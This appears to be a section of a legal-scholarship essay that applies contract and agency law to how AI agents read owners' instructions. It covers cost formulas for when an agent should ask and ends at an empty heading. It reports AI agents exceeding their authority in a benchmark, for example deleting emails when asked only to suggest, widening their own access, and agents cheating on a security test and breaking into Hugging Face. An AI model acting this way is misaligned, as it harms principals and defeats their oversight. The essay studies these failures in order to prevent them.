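The same two people may want the same contract read differently at different times. In *Merchant Law in a Merchant Court* (1996), the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein found evidence of this in the American grain trade. She criticized the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most American sales law. Under the Code, courts interpret a contract partly through trade custom and the parties' conduct, and they often let these override the written terms.

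Bernstein studied the National Grain and Feed Association, a trade body that has arbitrated disputes between its members since 1896. Its arbitrators are reluctant to use custom to interpret contracts, even though their industry expertise should make them better placed than any judge to do so. They do not let custom or past dealings change a written term or one of the association's trade rules.

Bernstein explains this by distinguishing the norms merchants follow to preserve a relationship from the norms they want in an end-game, when they no longer expect to deal with each other. A buyer who accepts a late load of grain from a regular supplier may only be protecting the relationship. She hasn't agreed that "by Friday" means "by Monday". If the supplier later goes bankrupt while owing her grain, she will want the contract enforced as written. If a court treats her past patience as evidence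 of what the contract means, she has a reason to be less patient next time.

In a later study of the cotton trade, Bernstein found that 54% of the cases one tribunal heard between 1975 and 1996 were clearly end-game disputes. One mill told her it would first contact the person who had made the agreement, discuss the facts and look for a reasonable settlement. It would go to arbitration only over something extreme, such as cotton that never arrived.

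AI agents do most of their work while the parties still have a relationship. Suppose the owner tells her agent to "collect overdue invoices under our standard terms". The terms allow a late fee and a stop on deliveries after 30 days, and a grain-trade arbitrator would probably enforce both. But the owner has never used either against a café that has bought from her for twelve years, and she would be horrified to lose its business over $80. An agent trained to read contracts on decided cases would have learned mostly from customers and suppliers who had stopped forgiving each other. This is a problem for Nay's proposal that AI systems learn from the record of settled disputes, because that record is a skewed sample of how people want their words read.

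Bernstein's theory rests on a few trades with unusually well-organised private tribunals. According to Gillette (2004), the Code's defenders reply that custom applies broadly in commerce and that Bernstein has at most identified conditions in which relying on it works badly. They may be right about sales law, but even that narrower finding is enough for the argument about AI agents, because it shows that a good rule for settling a dispute can be a poor guide to performing the contract.

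### Legal reading without a court

The best objection to the premise is that much legal reading never involves a judge. In a 2005 article quoted in Pierce's *How Agencies Should Give Meaning to the Statutes They Administer*, Jerry Mashaw called government agencies "by necessity, the primary official interpreters of federal statutes" and added that virtually nobody had asked how they do this.

In 2013 Christopher Walker sent a 195-question survey to 411 officials who drafted rules at nine US federal agencies, and 128 replied. *Lawmaking Within Federal Agencies and Without Judicial Review* (Walker 2017) reports how many used each interpretive tool. The table gives his main figures. Two more, for constitutional avoidance and dictionaries, come from a review of the survey on the legal website Jotwell.

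| Tool | What it involves | Drafters who reported using it |
|---|---|---|
| *Chevron* deference | Courts accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute | 90% |
| Whole act rule | Reading a provision in the light of the whole statute | 89% |
| Ordinary meaning | Giving words their everyday sense | 87% |
| *Mead* doctrine | Limits on when *Chevron* deference applies | 80% |
| Associated words | Reading a word in the light of its neighbours | 79% |
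| Legislative history | Using the record of how Congress made the statute | 76% |
| Constitutional avoidance | Preferring a reading that raises no constitutional doubt | 28% |
| Dictionaries | Looking words up | 19% |

Several of these figures support the reply. The drafters were reading statutes in order to act, much as an agent reads its instructions, and not to judge anyone. Large majorities used the linguistic canons, but far fewer used constitutional avoidance, which is closely tied to the courts' power to strike statutes down. This is roughly what one would expect if conduct rules, unlike decision rules, also apply to readers who are not judges.

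But the most popular tool, *Chevron* deference, was a decision rule, an instruction to courts about when to accept an agency's reading. Drafters cared about it because they could judge from it how much freedom they had. Between 2003 and 2013, agencies won 77.4% of the time when federal appeals courts applied the *Chevron* framework, and 93.8% of the time once a court had found the statute ambiguous. About two in five of Walker's respondents agreed, and about as many somewhat agreed, that an agency interprets more aggressively when it is confident of this deference, which Dan-Cohen would recognise as a side effect on conduct.

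Walker also asked whether drafters think about later judicial review when they interpret statutes. About 46% strongly agreed and 41% agreed. These readers worked outside a courtroom but with courts in mind, so they support the reply less than they first appear to. The survey also predates the Supreme Court's 2024 decision overturning *Chevron* (Stiglitz 2026), which gives drafters more reason to worry about how a judge would read the statute.

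Other officials read law with little prospect of a lawsuit. The Office of Legal Counsel, part of the US Justice Department, advises the president and federal agencies on what the law allows, and many of its opinions concern questions no court will hear. A president may veto a bill he thinks unconstitutional even if the Supreme Court would uphold it. Governments routinely interpret their own treaty obligations, and the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between them only if they have consented to its jurisdiction. These officials still use recognisably legal methods, so legal interpretation evidently does not require the prospect of a court ruling.

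Reading to act may still need someone to check it, however. A sceptical colleague, a congressional committee or the next administration may read a government lawyer's written opinion. A state that stretches a treaty term can expect other states to protest, or to stretch the same term against it. Federal agencies usually publish a proposed rule and take public comments before the final rule takes effect. *Statutory Interpretation or Public Administration* (2007) criticises the *Chevron* cases for replacing the statutes that set out such procedures, chiefly the Administrative Procedure Act, with judge-made norms. If that criticism is right, courts are not the most important check on how agencies read.

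An AI agent has few of these restraints unless someone adds them. It does not have to write an opinion before it acts, and no outsider comments on its view of "use". Its principal can object, but only if she finds out in time. Requiring the agent to state its reading before acting on it would be a simple version of what agencies do with proposed rules. The reply therefore shows that courts are not essential, but it is much less reassuring about an agent whose reading nobody sees until after it has acted.

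### Rulings in advance

Courts sometimes interpret a document before anything has gone wrong. A trustee manages property for other people under the terms of a document, often a will. If he has a real doubt about what the document means, he can ask a court for instructions before acting. Say the will tells him to spend the income on "the support of my husband", and the husband wants to move into an expensive nursing home. The trustee can ask a judge whether "support" covers the nursing home, and the other beneficiaries can argue that it doesn't. If he discloses the facts and follows the judge's order, they generally cannot sue him for it later.

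A declaratory judgment works in a similar way. A tenant who is unsure whether her lease allows her to sublet can ask a court to declare her rights, instead of subletting and waiting for the landlord to sue. US federal courts will do this only when there is an actual controversy, so they won't rule on a hypothetical lease.

These procedures count against the claim that legal reading always comes after the event. The judge in the trustee's case faces an uncertain future, as an agent does. The procedures also suggest that a careful reader who must act on a doubtful text when the stakes are high should ask someone with the authority to answer. The law does not expect a trustee to resolve every doubt alone by applying the canons.

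A trustee goes to court partly because the person who wrote the will is dead and can't be asked what it means. The business owner is available, so she can tell the agent what she meant by "use", which no judge could do, and she doesn't need to hire a lawyer to answer.

### How often agents ask

An AI agent can often ask the only person whose intention matters, which is an advantage over most legal readers. A judge cannot ask the Congress of 1964 what it meant by a statute. Even agencies that help write statutes may not pass on what they learned. According to Jotwell's review, 78% of Walker's respondents said their agency always or often had a technical role in drafting the statutes it administers, but only 29% regularly took part themselves.

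*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stay within the authority their principals give them. The researchers collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its principal authorised, and expanded them into 286 tasks in a simulated environment. For each task they recorded the instruction, what would count as finishing it, and which actions would exceed the agent's authority. The agent was able to take those actions, but could always finish the task without them.

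The experiment tested four models on all the tasks, each at low and high reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and framework. A separate AI model judged the runs, and a human who checked a sample of 100 agreed with its verdicts on authority 97% of the time.

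The agents overstepped at almost the same rate with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high effort (19.1%), which is evidence against the expectation that misreadings will disappear once models think for longer. They also overstepped when no one was attacking them. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, they exceeded their authority in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% of runs where someone had planted malicious instructions.

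Only some of these oversteps look like misreading. In one task, the principal wanted the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum, and the agent posted a reply through the principal's account that included sensitive code. "Consult" could perhaps cover asking a question there, so the agent may have misread the word, although a sensible reader would have left out the code. In the example that opens Zhang and colleagues' paper, Emily asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete, and it archives and deletes some itself. It is hard to read "suggest" as "delete" under any canon. The study counts both kinds of overstep, so its 19.2% figure is not an estimate of how often agents misread.

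The agents could contact a simulated principal at any time. The principal approved proposals within the agent's authority, refused the others, and answered questions, but did not volunteer the limits of that authority. Agents consulted it before finishing in only 31.8% of runs. The rate was 45.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Agents that consulted the principal exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. After adjusting for model, framework, reasoning effort and task setting, such as finance or travel, the researchers estimated that the odds of overstepping were about 40% lower when agents consulted. Agents that consulted overstepped less often for every model and framework.

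Agents were not randomly assigned to ask, so we can't conclude that asking prevents a third of oversteps. The adjustment accounts for a task's broad setting but not for how clear its particular limits were, and agents may be more likely to ask where they can already see a limit. Any question to the principal also counted as consulting, whether or not it concerned the agent's authority, which may partly explain why one in seven consulting runs still went wrong.

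The simulated principal was also easier to deal with than most people, because it answered when contacted and never changed its mind. Real principals are sometimes away, contradict themselves, and start approving requests automatically when asked too often. How often an agent should ask them depends on how much harm a wrong action would do and who would bear it. Still, an agent that consults in fewer than a third of runs, when a patient principal is always available, is wasting its main advantage over a judge, which is the chance to ask before acting.

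Timing also matters. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (November 2026) is a benchmark that tracks how agents widen their own authority over a series of steps, without being attacked, because more access looks useful. The most common failure was collecting too much data early in the task. Expanding the goal or continuing past the agreed time formed a separate group of failures that came later. A rule that the agent must ask before it cancels anything would catch some of the later failures, but by then the agent might already have read the staff's email to find out who was still using what.

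## Remedies and who bears the cost of a wrong reading

A court can make a contractor pay for misreading an order, which gives contractors a reason to read carefully. The people who write contracts and laws also have a reason to write clearly, because some interpretive doctrines resolve ambiguity by deciding who bears the loss. An AI agent pays nothing when it misreads an instruction, and the loss often falls on the person who wrote the instruction.

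### Doctrines that move a loss

Under the rule of *contra proferentem*, courts read an ambiguous contract against its drafter. Suppose a home insurance policy excludes damage from "flood", and a burst water main fills a customer's basement. If a court finds the word ambiguous, it will probably adopt the customer's reading, and the insurer will have to pay. The insurer sells the same policy to a hundred thousand households, so it has a good reason to define "flood" in the next edition. The rule improves the wording because the insurer learns of the ruling, pays the claim and can rewrite the policy.

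The rule of lenity, which favours the defendant, can have the same effect on legislators. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context* (2025) cites *United States v. Santos* (2008), about a law against using the "proceeds" of crime for certain purposes. The word could mean all of a criminal business's receipts or only its profits. A plurality of the Supreme Court chose profits, because that reading is always better for the defendant. Congress amended the law the next year to cover gross receipts.

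Better drafting is more a side effect of lenity than its purpose. A SCOTUSblog commentary traces the rule to fair warning and to the separation of powers, since lenity stops judges from punishing more than the legislature clearly chose to punish.

The economists and legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner generalised the idea in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). When a contract is silent on some point, a court supplies a default term. Ayres and Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a term that at least one party would dislike, rather than the obvious choice of the term most people would have wanted, so that this party has a reason to raise the subject before signing. They called this a penalty default.

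Under American sales law, if a contract for goods leaves out the price, a court can fill in a reasonable one, but if it leaves out the quantity, the court will generally refuse to enforce the contract. The parties can write down a quantity in seconds, while a court would struggle to work out later how many tons of coal they had in mind.

Ayres and Gertner explained the English case of *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854) in a similar way. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft to the manufacturer of the replacement. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits because he had no reason to expect that loss. After that ruling, a miller with an unusual amount at stake knows to tell the carrier in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

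### Applying these rules to the principal

An agent that read its owner's message against her would have to choose whichever reading left her worse off. Suppose the document store in the subscriptions example costs $15 a month. Keeping it wastes at most that amount each month, while closing it destroys the firm's old records, so the agent would close it. In the insurance case, the customer receives what the insurer loses, but here nobody receives anything and the vendor also loses a customer.

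Losing her records might well teach the owner to write more carefully, but she uses an agent partly so that she doesn't have to write like an insurer's lawyer. A bookkeeper who deliberately chose the harmful reading to teach his employer about drafting would be disloyal, and under the Restatement's test an agent should read instructions in light of its duty of loyalty.

Penalty defaults are easier to adapt because their purpose is to prompt disclosure. An agent asked to cancel an owner's services could treat her silence about deleting data as a refusal of permission. It would cancel the services that hold no data, leave the document store open, and tell her why. She could then approve cancelling the store in one sentence. The delay is short, and no court is needed. But if the agent doesn't tell her, she will keep paying for a service she asked it to cancel.

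*Contra proferentem* still makes sense in a dispute between the owner and a company that wrote something for her to rely on. Suppose the agent's developer designed a confirmation screen with the question "Tidy up unused accounts?" and she pressed yes. A court could fairly read the vagueness against the developer, who would then have a reason to mention deletion on the screen. The agent shouldn't count on such a ruling. If a vendor's terms don't make clear whether closing an account erases the files, the agent should assume it does.

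### Posner's formula

Posner (2004), in *The Law and Economics of Contract Interpretation*, analyses the trade-offs behind such doctrines. Richard Posner was then a federal appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic study of law. His formula adds up what a contract costs from the first draft to the end of any lawsuit. In slightly simplified notation, it is

C = x + p(y + z + e)

- C is the total cost.
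- x is what the parties spend on negotiating and drafting.
- p is the probability of a lawsuit, which falls as the parties spend more on x.
- y is what the parties spend on the lawsuit.
- z is what the lawsuit costs the court system.
- e is the cost of mistakes the court may make in interpreting the contract.

Suppose a lawsuit over a contract would cost $40,000 for the parties' lawyers, $5,000 for the court and $15,000 for the risk of a wrong ruling, or $60,000 in total. With the contract as it stands, the chance of a lawsuit is 2%, so the expected cost is 0.02 × $60,000 = $1,200. Spending another $500 on drafting would cut the chance to 1% and bring the total expected cost to $500 + 0.01 × $60,000 = $1,100, saving $100 on average. The extra drafting would not be worth paying for if a lawsuit cost less than $50,000.

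The formula also helps explain doctrines about evidence. Under the "four corners" rule, which Posner discusses, a court interprets a written contract without evidence from outside the document. That makes trials cheaper, lowering y and z, but it may increase e if the court misses something important. Like Sunstein and Vermeule, Posner stresses that the right doctrine depends on who is interpreting. An AI agent that can search its owner's email quickly saves much less by excluding outside evidence, though privacy may still be a good reason to keep the agent out of her email.

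### When an agent should ask

If no lawsuit follows a misreading, y and z drop out of the formula. The mistake in e is now the agent's and not a court's, and the principal bears it. Let q be the chance that the agent misreads the instruction and L the loss if it does. The total cost is then

C = x + qL

If a wrong reading would cost $60,000 and $500 of careful drafting cuts its probability from 2% to 1%, the drafting is worthwhile because it reduces the expected loss by $600. But few everyday instructions have that much at stake. With $300 at stake, the owner would be spending $500 worth of effort to save $3, so it is sensible for her to write short, vague messages.

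The agent has a cheaper way to reduce the risk, which is to ask. Let k be the cost of asking, mainly the owner's time and any delay. If her answer would settle the doubt, asking pays when

qL > k

Suppose an agent has a 3% chance of misreading an instruction, and asking a question costs $1. The agent should ask if a mistake would cost more than about $33, the point at which the expected loss equals the cost of asking. A $200 mistake has an expected loss of $6, so the agent should ask, but a $5 mistake has an expected loss of 15 cents, so it should go ahead.

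Answers don't always settle the doubt. The owner may reply "whatever you think is best", or answer a different question. If asking removes only half the risk, the break-even loss doubles to about $67. Frequent questions also tire the owner, so an agent should combine several questions in one message.

The most serious difficulty is that the agent has to estimate q itself, and an agent that has misread an instruction may be quite sure it has understood. In that case, following the formula leads to the wrong decision. If the agent in the subscriptions example put the chance of error at one in a thousand, it would calculate an expected loss of 20 cents on a $200 mistake and cancel without asking.

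The size and permanence of the loss are often easier to check. For example, the owner or developer can find out in advance whether the vendor's system erases an account's files when the account is closed. A simple rule would be for the agent to ask before any step that nobody can undo, however confident it is. Some of these questions would be needless, but at $1 each, a hundred of them cost less than one $200 mistake. L should also include harm to other people, such as an employee who kept her own work in the document store.

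### Money and things that money cannot replace

Whether harm is permanent matters less to a court, which can award money. The lender that sued Smith wanted only money with interest, which would have remedied its whole complaint. Even when someone destroys a unique object, a court can estimate its value and order payment. A human contractor can therefore act on a reasonable reading, knowing that a court can later decide who pays if he is wrong.

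An AI agent has no money of its own to pay for a mistake, and nothing guarantees that anyone will revisit its decision, so it matters which losses the owner can reverse herself. If the agent wrongly keeps the document store for another week, she loses about $3.50 and can still cancel, but if it wrongly closes the store, she can't get the records back. The agent should not treat these mistakes as equally serious, even if the wording of her message makes them look equally likely.

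Courts reason in much the same way when they have to act before they know the facts. A party may ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that typically keeps things as they are until trial. In US federal courts, the party must show that without the order it is likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not repair later. An agent would do better to borrow this test than the rules courts use to divide losses afterwards.

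### DeMott: the software is a tool

Whether anyone compensates the owner depends on whom the law holds responsible. In *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), Deborah DeMott, the sole Reporter for the Restatement (Third) of Agency, argues that agentic AI is "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and is not the legal agent of either. Mik (2026) reviews her argument in *A Warning on Agentic AI*. DeMott's view fits the Restatement's treatment of computer programs. A legal agent must also have assets of its own, because it is liable for losses it causes. Software has no legal capacity, however complex or independent it is.

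In Smith's case, the court could put the loss on either the lender or Smith. If Smith had been software, the lender would have had nobody to recover from. When an AI agent misreads an instruction and harms an outsider, responsibility falls, on DeMott's view, on the people behind the tool, starting with the user. When only the user is harmed, she bears the loss unless she can recover it from the developer or another company.

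DeMott thinks parts of agency law could help outsiders. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a business may be bound by what someone does in its name if its conduct led others to believe the person had authority. The doctrine could also apply to a business that presents a tool as able to act for it. Mik replies that applying it this way may be unnecessary, since the user of a tool is responsible for it anyway. She also doubts that people dealing with a company's shopping bot think of the bot and the company as separate.

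In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and awarded him C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal did not need to decide whether the chatbot was an agent.

Treating the software as a legal agent could even make things worse for the owner. Agency law treats a principal as knowing the material facts that her agent knows. If the agent had loaded the vendor's page warning that closure deletes all files, the vendor could argue that the owner is legally responsible for knowing this, even though she never saw the warning. DeMott suggests that the rule might simplify litigation. Mik urges caution, because the rule was made for knowledge in human brains, and information in a neural network's weights is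 hard to extract. It is easier to prove that the agent loaded a page, since a log may record it.

DeMott also warns against borrowing selectively from agency law as an analogy, because its terms can lose the legal details that give them meaning. The warning is fair for work such as *Governing AI Agents*, but it matters less for interpretation, because a developer can train software to interpret words as a reasonable person in its position would without claiming that the software owes legal duties or can be sued.

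### Undo functions and spending caps

The best substitute for a remedy may be a system in which mistakes are easy to reverse. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that modern software engineering already addresses several concerns about AI agents, in ways arguably stronger than the law's discipline of human agents. They point especially to client-server architecture, in which one program sends a request and another computer controls whether it is carried out. A vendor's server could block the erasure of an account for 30 days, however the customer's software had interpreted its instructions.

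Some services already build in such a delay. Amazon's cloud business makes customers wait at least seven days before it deletes an encryption key, because data locked with that key becomes unreadable afterwards. Gmail can hold an outgoing message for up to 30 seconds so the sender can take it back. That is enough time to catch a wrong address, but it wouldn't help an owner who discovers a mistake at the end of the month.

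An undo function can make asking unnecessary, but it is worth much less to an owner who rarely checks what the agent has done. In the earlier example, there was a 3% chance of a misreading that would cost $200. Suppose the owner has a 90% chance of noticing the mistake in time, and reversing it costs $2. The average loss from a misreading is then 0.9 × $2 + 0.1 × $200 = $21.80. The expected loss from going ahead is 3% of that, or about 65 cents, so a $1 question is no longer worth asking. If the chance of noticing falls below about 84%, the question becomes worth asking again.

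Spending caps limit L. If the agent pays with a card that has a $30 limit, and the limit covers everything a purchase could cost the owner, a 3% chance of misreading creates an expected loss of at most 90 cents. The agent can then buy office supplies without asking. But a cap doesn't help in the subscriptions case, where the agent spent no money and its mistake showed up in the accounts as a saving. The owner also needs limits on deleting files, sending messages and giving other people access.

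### Insurance and liability

Insurance can spread losses that an undo function doesn't prevent. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, developed by the startup Armilla, that covers companies sued by customers or other outsiders over an AI tool's mistakes. A company like Air Canada could use such cover. The subscriptions owner would need a different kind, because the loss is her own and nobody has sued her. Insurers could also make backups or approval steps a condition of cover, which would probably help her more than the payout.

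Liability could partly serve as a remedy if it fell on the people who build or deploy the agent. A developer who has to pay for misreadings has a reason to train agents to ask for clarification, and a business that deploys them has a reason to require approval for risky steps, even if the threat of damages may not deter the software itself. Jones Walker, a law firm, lists approval gates, logs and testing records among the evidence that can help show a company supervised its system reasonably. In the paper the firm was discussing, Gervais and Nay argue that existing doctrines can attribute responsibility for AI systems without making the systems legal persons.

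In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. These persons have always acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. AI agents can act without legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human is responsible for them. Giving an agent legal personality would not by itself provide a human to hold responsible.

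With an ordinary business tool, the problem may be too many possible defendants. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape how an agent behaves. If the subscriptions agent misread "use", the model's developer might blame the company that wrote the cancellation software, and that company might blame the owner's vague message. *Agentic AI Part II*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, says American courts will probably use familiar frameworks such as agency law, product liability and the contracts between the parties. A software company's contract often limits what the company has to pay, which leaves a small customer with little to recover.

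Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, propose sorting AI systems by how risky they are and whether someone can answer for them. Their scheme, described in Farrar (2026), *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, draws on medieval English law about dogs, foxes and wolves. New York City's business chatbot is like a small pet dog. It gave bad advice, telling employers they could take a share of workers' tips, but the city was clearly responsible for it. A patient-triage system in an emergency room is like a dangerous dog whose owner needs closer regulation. The wolves are high-risk systems that no accountable person controls.

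Farrar compares the wolves to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a security test reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The comparison is imperfect because everyone knew the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI had lost control of them, but an injured party could still have pursued the company. Most misreadings of office instructions will be at the tame end of the scheme, with an obvious deployer and a fairly small loss.

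US law on this is still unsettled. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) discusses the AI AGENT Act of 2026, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced to create a federal framework for consumer-facing agents. Any rule that makes developers pay for misreadings will also have to account for the cost of asking. A developer who pays for wrong cancellations but not for needless questions has an incentive to sell an agent that asks about everything, leaving the owner to pay $1 per question.

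## Precedent and how readings accumulate

Courts decide who pays for a misreading, and over time they also accumulate readings that people have argued over and tested. An AI agent's readings do not accumulate this way on their own, although developers and principals both keep records that somewhat resemble precedent.

### From a dispute to a rule

Most court decisions set no precedent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, the parties in most cases agree about the law and argue about what happened. If the owner and the contractor in the subscriptions case disagreed only about whether she had sent a certain email, the judge would decide whom to believe, and the decision would not help anyone else interpret instructions.

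Suppose instead that both sides agree on the facts. The vendor's page warned the contractor that closing the account would delete the files, and he closed it without asking. He argues that an agent may act on any reasonable reading, but she argues that he may not when he knows that one reading will destroy her property. The trial judge finds for her, he appeals, and the appeal court publishes an opinion. A typical opinion sets out the facts, the disputed legal question, the court's ruling and reasoning, and the result.

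The holding is the part of a ruling that binds later courts. Here it might be that an agent is liable if the instruction was ambiguous, he had warning that one reading would destroy the principal's property, and he acted on that reading without asking. A passing remark about what would have happened if the owner had kept a backup would not be binding.

The scope of a holding isn't always clear. In one British case, a manufacturer was liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The decision could have been read to cover only drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. In the subscriptions case, later judges would have to decide whether "property" includes a half-finished spreadsheet.

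A later court bound by the decision must either follow it or distinguish it. To follow it, the court applies the same rule to a new case with the same three features. To distinguish it, the court points to a further fact that makes a difference. Suppose the next contractor had tried for a week to reach the owner, and the account was about to renew for $5,000. The court could add this as a fourth condition and find for the contractor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the new rule must keep all the conditions of the old one and still fit the result of the first case. A rule can therefore gain exceptions for years without any court declaring it wrong.

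A court with enough authority can also overrule the decision. Appeal courts that overrule their own decisions usually require more than a belief that the earlier judges were wrong. They may require, for example, that the mistake was plain. Until it is overruled, the decision binds even lower-court judges who think it was wrong.

People do not normally treat their own past choices as binding precedent. An owner who cancelled an archive last year hasn't committed herself to cancelling the next one. An agent should treat her past choices as good evidence of what she wants, but she can change her mind without showing how the new case differs from the old one.

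### Letting courts disagree

The United States has thirteen federal courts of appeals, and a ruling by one does not bind the others. When they read a statute differently, the Supreme Court can settle the question, but it often waits until several have ruled. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg defended this practice in a 1995 dissent, arguing that a variety of lower-court opinions on a new problem can lead to a better informed and more lasting decision. Meanwhile, the same federal statute may mean one thing in Ohio and another in Texas, which is hard on people who lose a case in one state that they would have won in the other.

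Waiting for several lower courts to rule gives the Supreme Court several sets of reasons, written by judges who were free to reject each other's. It also gives the Court facts that the first lower court didn't have. If one court predicted that a broad reading would ruin small businesses, and another adopted it anyway, there may now be some evidence of whether it did. When courts that were free to disagree all reach the same reading, the text is probably clearer than the losing lawyers said.

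All this depends on the courts reasoning independently. If the second court copies the first, its agreement adds almost nothing. The same goes for AI models. The five judges in the experiment by He and colleagues came from three model families, and their disagreements showed which rules most needed attention. Five copies of one model would probably have disagreed less often and revealed less. A developer that gives all its customers the same model won't see this kind of disagreement unless it runs different versions.

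### Which disputes reach a court

Precedents come only from disputes that somebody takes to court, and those are not typical disputes. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, built a model of which ones get there. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain it as follows. Every dispute has a place on a line that measures how far the defendant departed from the legal standard, and the plaintiff wins if it lies beyond a fixed point. Both sides know where that point is, but each can only estimate where their own dispute lies. They go to trial if

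P₁ − P₂ > (C − S) / J

- P₁ is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win.
- P₂ is the defendant's estimate of the same chance.
- C is what a trial would cost the two sides together.
- S is what settling would cost them together.
- J is the amount at stake.

Suppose $20,000 is at stake, a trial would cost $6,000 and settling would cost $1,000. Settling saves $5,000, a quarter of the stakes, so the two sides go to trial only if their estimates of the plaintiff's chances differ by more than 25 percentage points. Say the defendant places the dispute one standard deviation further towards the defence than the plaintiff does. If the plaintiff thinks it lies exactly on the dividing point, she puts her chances at 50% and the defendant puts them at 16%, a gap of 34 points, so they go to trial. If she thinks it lies two standard deviations on the losing side, she puts her chances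 at about 2% and the defendant puts them at 0.1%, so they settle. The disputes that go to trial are therefore mostly those near the dividing point.

Priest and Klein are better known for predicting that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs will win about half of all trials. Klerman and Lee report that most other models of litigation do not support this prediction and that the evidence for it is modest. Nearly every model and a large body of evidence support the more basic claim that trials are not a random sample of disputes.

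The formula also shows why an office assistant's work almost never reaches a court. If $200 is at stake and a trial would cost $5,000 more than settling, the right-hand side is 25. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so in this model the parties settle however much they disagree about their chances of winning. A cheap tribunal can make small claims worth pursuing, as it did for the Air Canada customer's claim of a few hundred dollars, but that tribunal's decisions do not bind it in later cases.

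Court records therefore contain a lot about the edges of a word's meaning and very little about its ordinary use. This is another problem for Nay's proposal to train AI systems on them, besides the one raised by Bernstein's angry merchants. An agent that had learned mainly from close cases might find an ambiguity in "cancel the gym app" when the firm has exactly one gym app. No cases would cover most of what it does, such as moving meetings and renaming files. Ordinary usage and some knowledge of the owner are better guides for this work. Past disputes become useful when the agent sees two readings that a sensible person might hold.

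### Rules made from one memorable case

The US Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that great cases and hard cases make bad law. Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), argues that ordinary cases may do so too. A judge who announces a rule for many disputes has only one of them in front of her. Schauer draws on psychological research on the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. A person buying insurance a week after a hurricane will overestimate the chance of another. Similarly, a judge may take the dispute before her to be typical and write a rule that suits few others.

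Sherwin replied in the same law review issue that judges also consult earlier decisions and look for analogies in them, which gives them a wider view of what a proposed rule would do. This is a fair answer for a court with many past cases, but it is less useful for a family or a club, where, as Schauer notes, a single event often prompts a new rule.

The owner of a small business is in the same position. After losing her archive, she may well tell the agent never to cancel anything without asking her. The agent saves the rule, and a year later it still asks her before canceling a $4 stock-photo trial. She might have written a more sensible rule if she had first reviewed everything the firm pays for. Rachlinski observes that legislatures, which start from general principles, often answer a question differently from courts, which start from one dispute. For example, many state legislatures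 have capped the damages that injured people can recover, but no court has set a fixed cap.

### What an AI agent has instead

An agent's training data, worked examples in its developer's guidance, and a memory of one principal's corrections could serve some of the functions of precedent. The table compares them with a published appeal decision.

| | Public? | Gives reasons? | Binding? | Open to overruling? |
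|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal decision | Yes | Yes | Yes, on lower courts | Yes, by a court with the authority |
| Training data | Mostly not | Rarely | No, though it shapes every answer | Only by further training |
| Worked examples | Sometimes | Often, briefly | Only as far as the model follows them | Yes, by the developer |
| Memory of corrections | No, though the principal may be able to read it | Seldom | Only if the agent finds the note and follows it | Yes, by the principal |

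Training data is the weakest substitute. In a common training method, annotators pick the better of two answers. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, point out that these choices don't record the annotators' reasons, or which principle they favored when two conflicted. They examined two datasets of such choices and found that annotators often exercised their discretion arbitrarily. Models trained on the choices also ranked the principles in their own ways. Later judges would be in a similar position if a court published only the names of the winners.

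Worked examples resemble legal precedents. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public guidance on how its models should behave, includes sample requests with good and bad answers and short comments explaining the difference. But no opposing party has argued about these examples, and OpenAI can replace one without explaining what was wrong with it.

The corrections an agent remembers come from the only person with authority over what the instruction means, but the usual fault is that the agent's notes record too little. An agent cannot work out from "Owner wants to keep the document store" what to do about the photo library. A better note would read "kept the document store because it held the only copy of the old records, although nobody had logged in for 90 days". The agent could follow that note for a photo library with no backup, and distinguish it for one that the firm has copied elsewhere.

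A judge's opinions keep their force after she retires, and her successor has to follow or distinguish them. Replacing a model, by contrast, discards the habits of reading stored in its weights. The new model may have learned from much of the same data, but nothing obliges it to read "use" as the old one did, and the owner may not be told if the reading changes. Worked examples and saved notes are text, so they can survive if the developer carries them over, though the new model may rely on them more or less than the old one did.

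### Attempts to build precedent for AI

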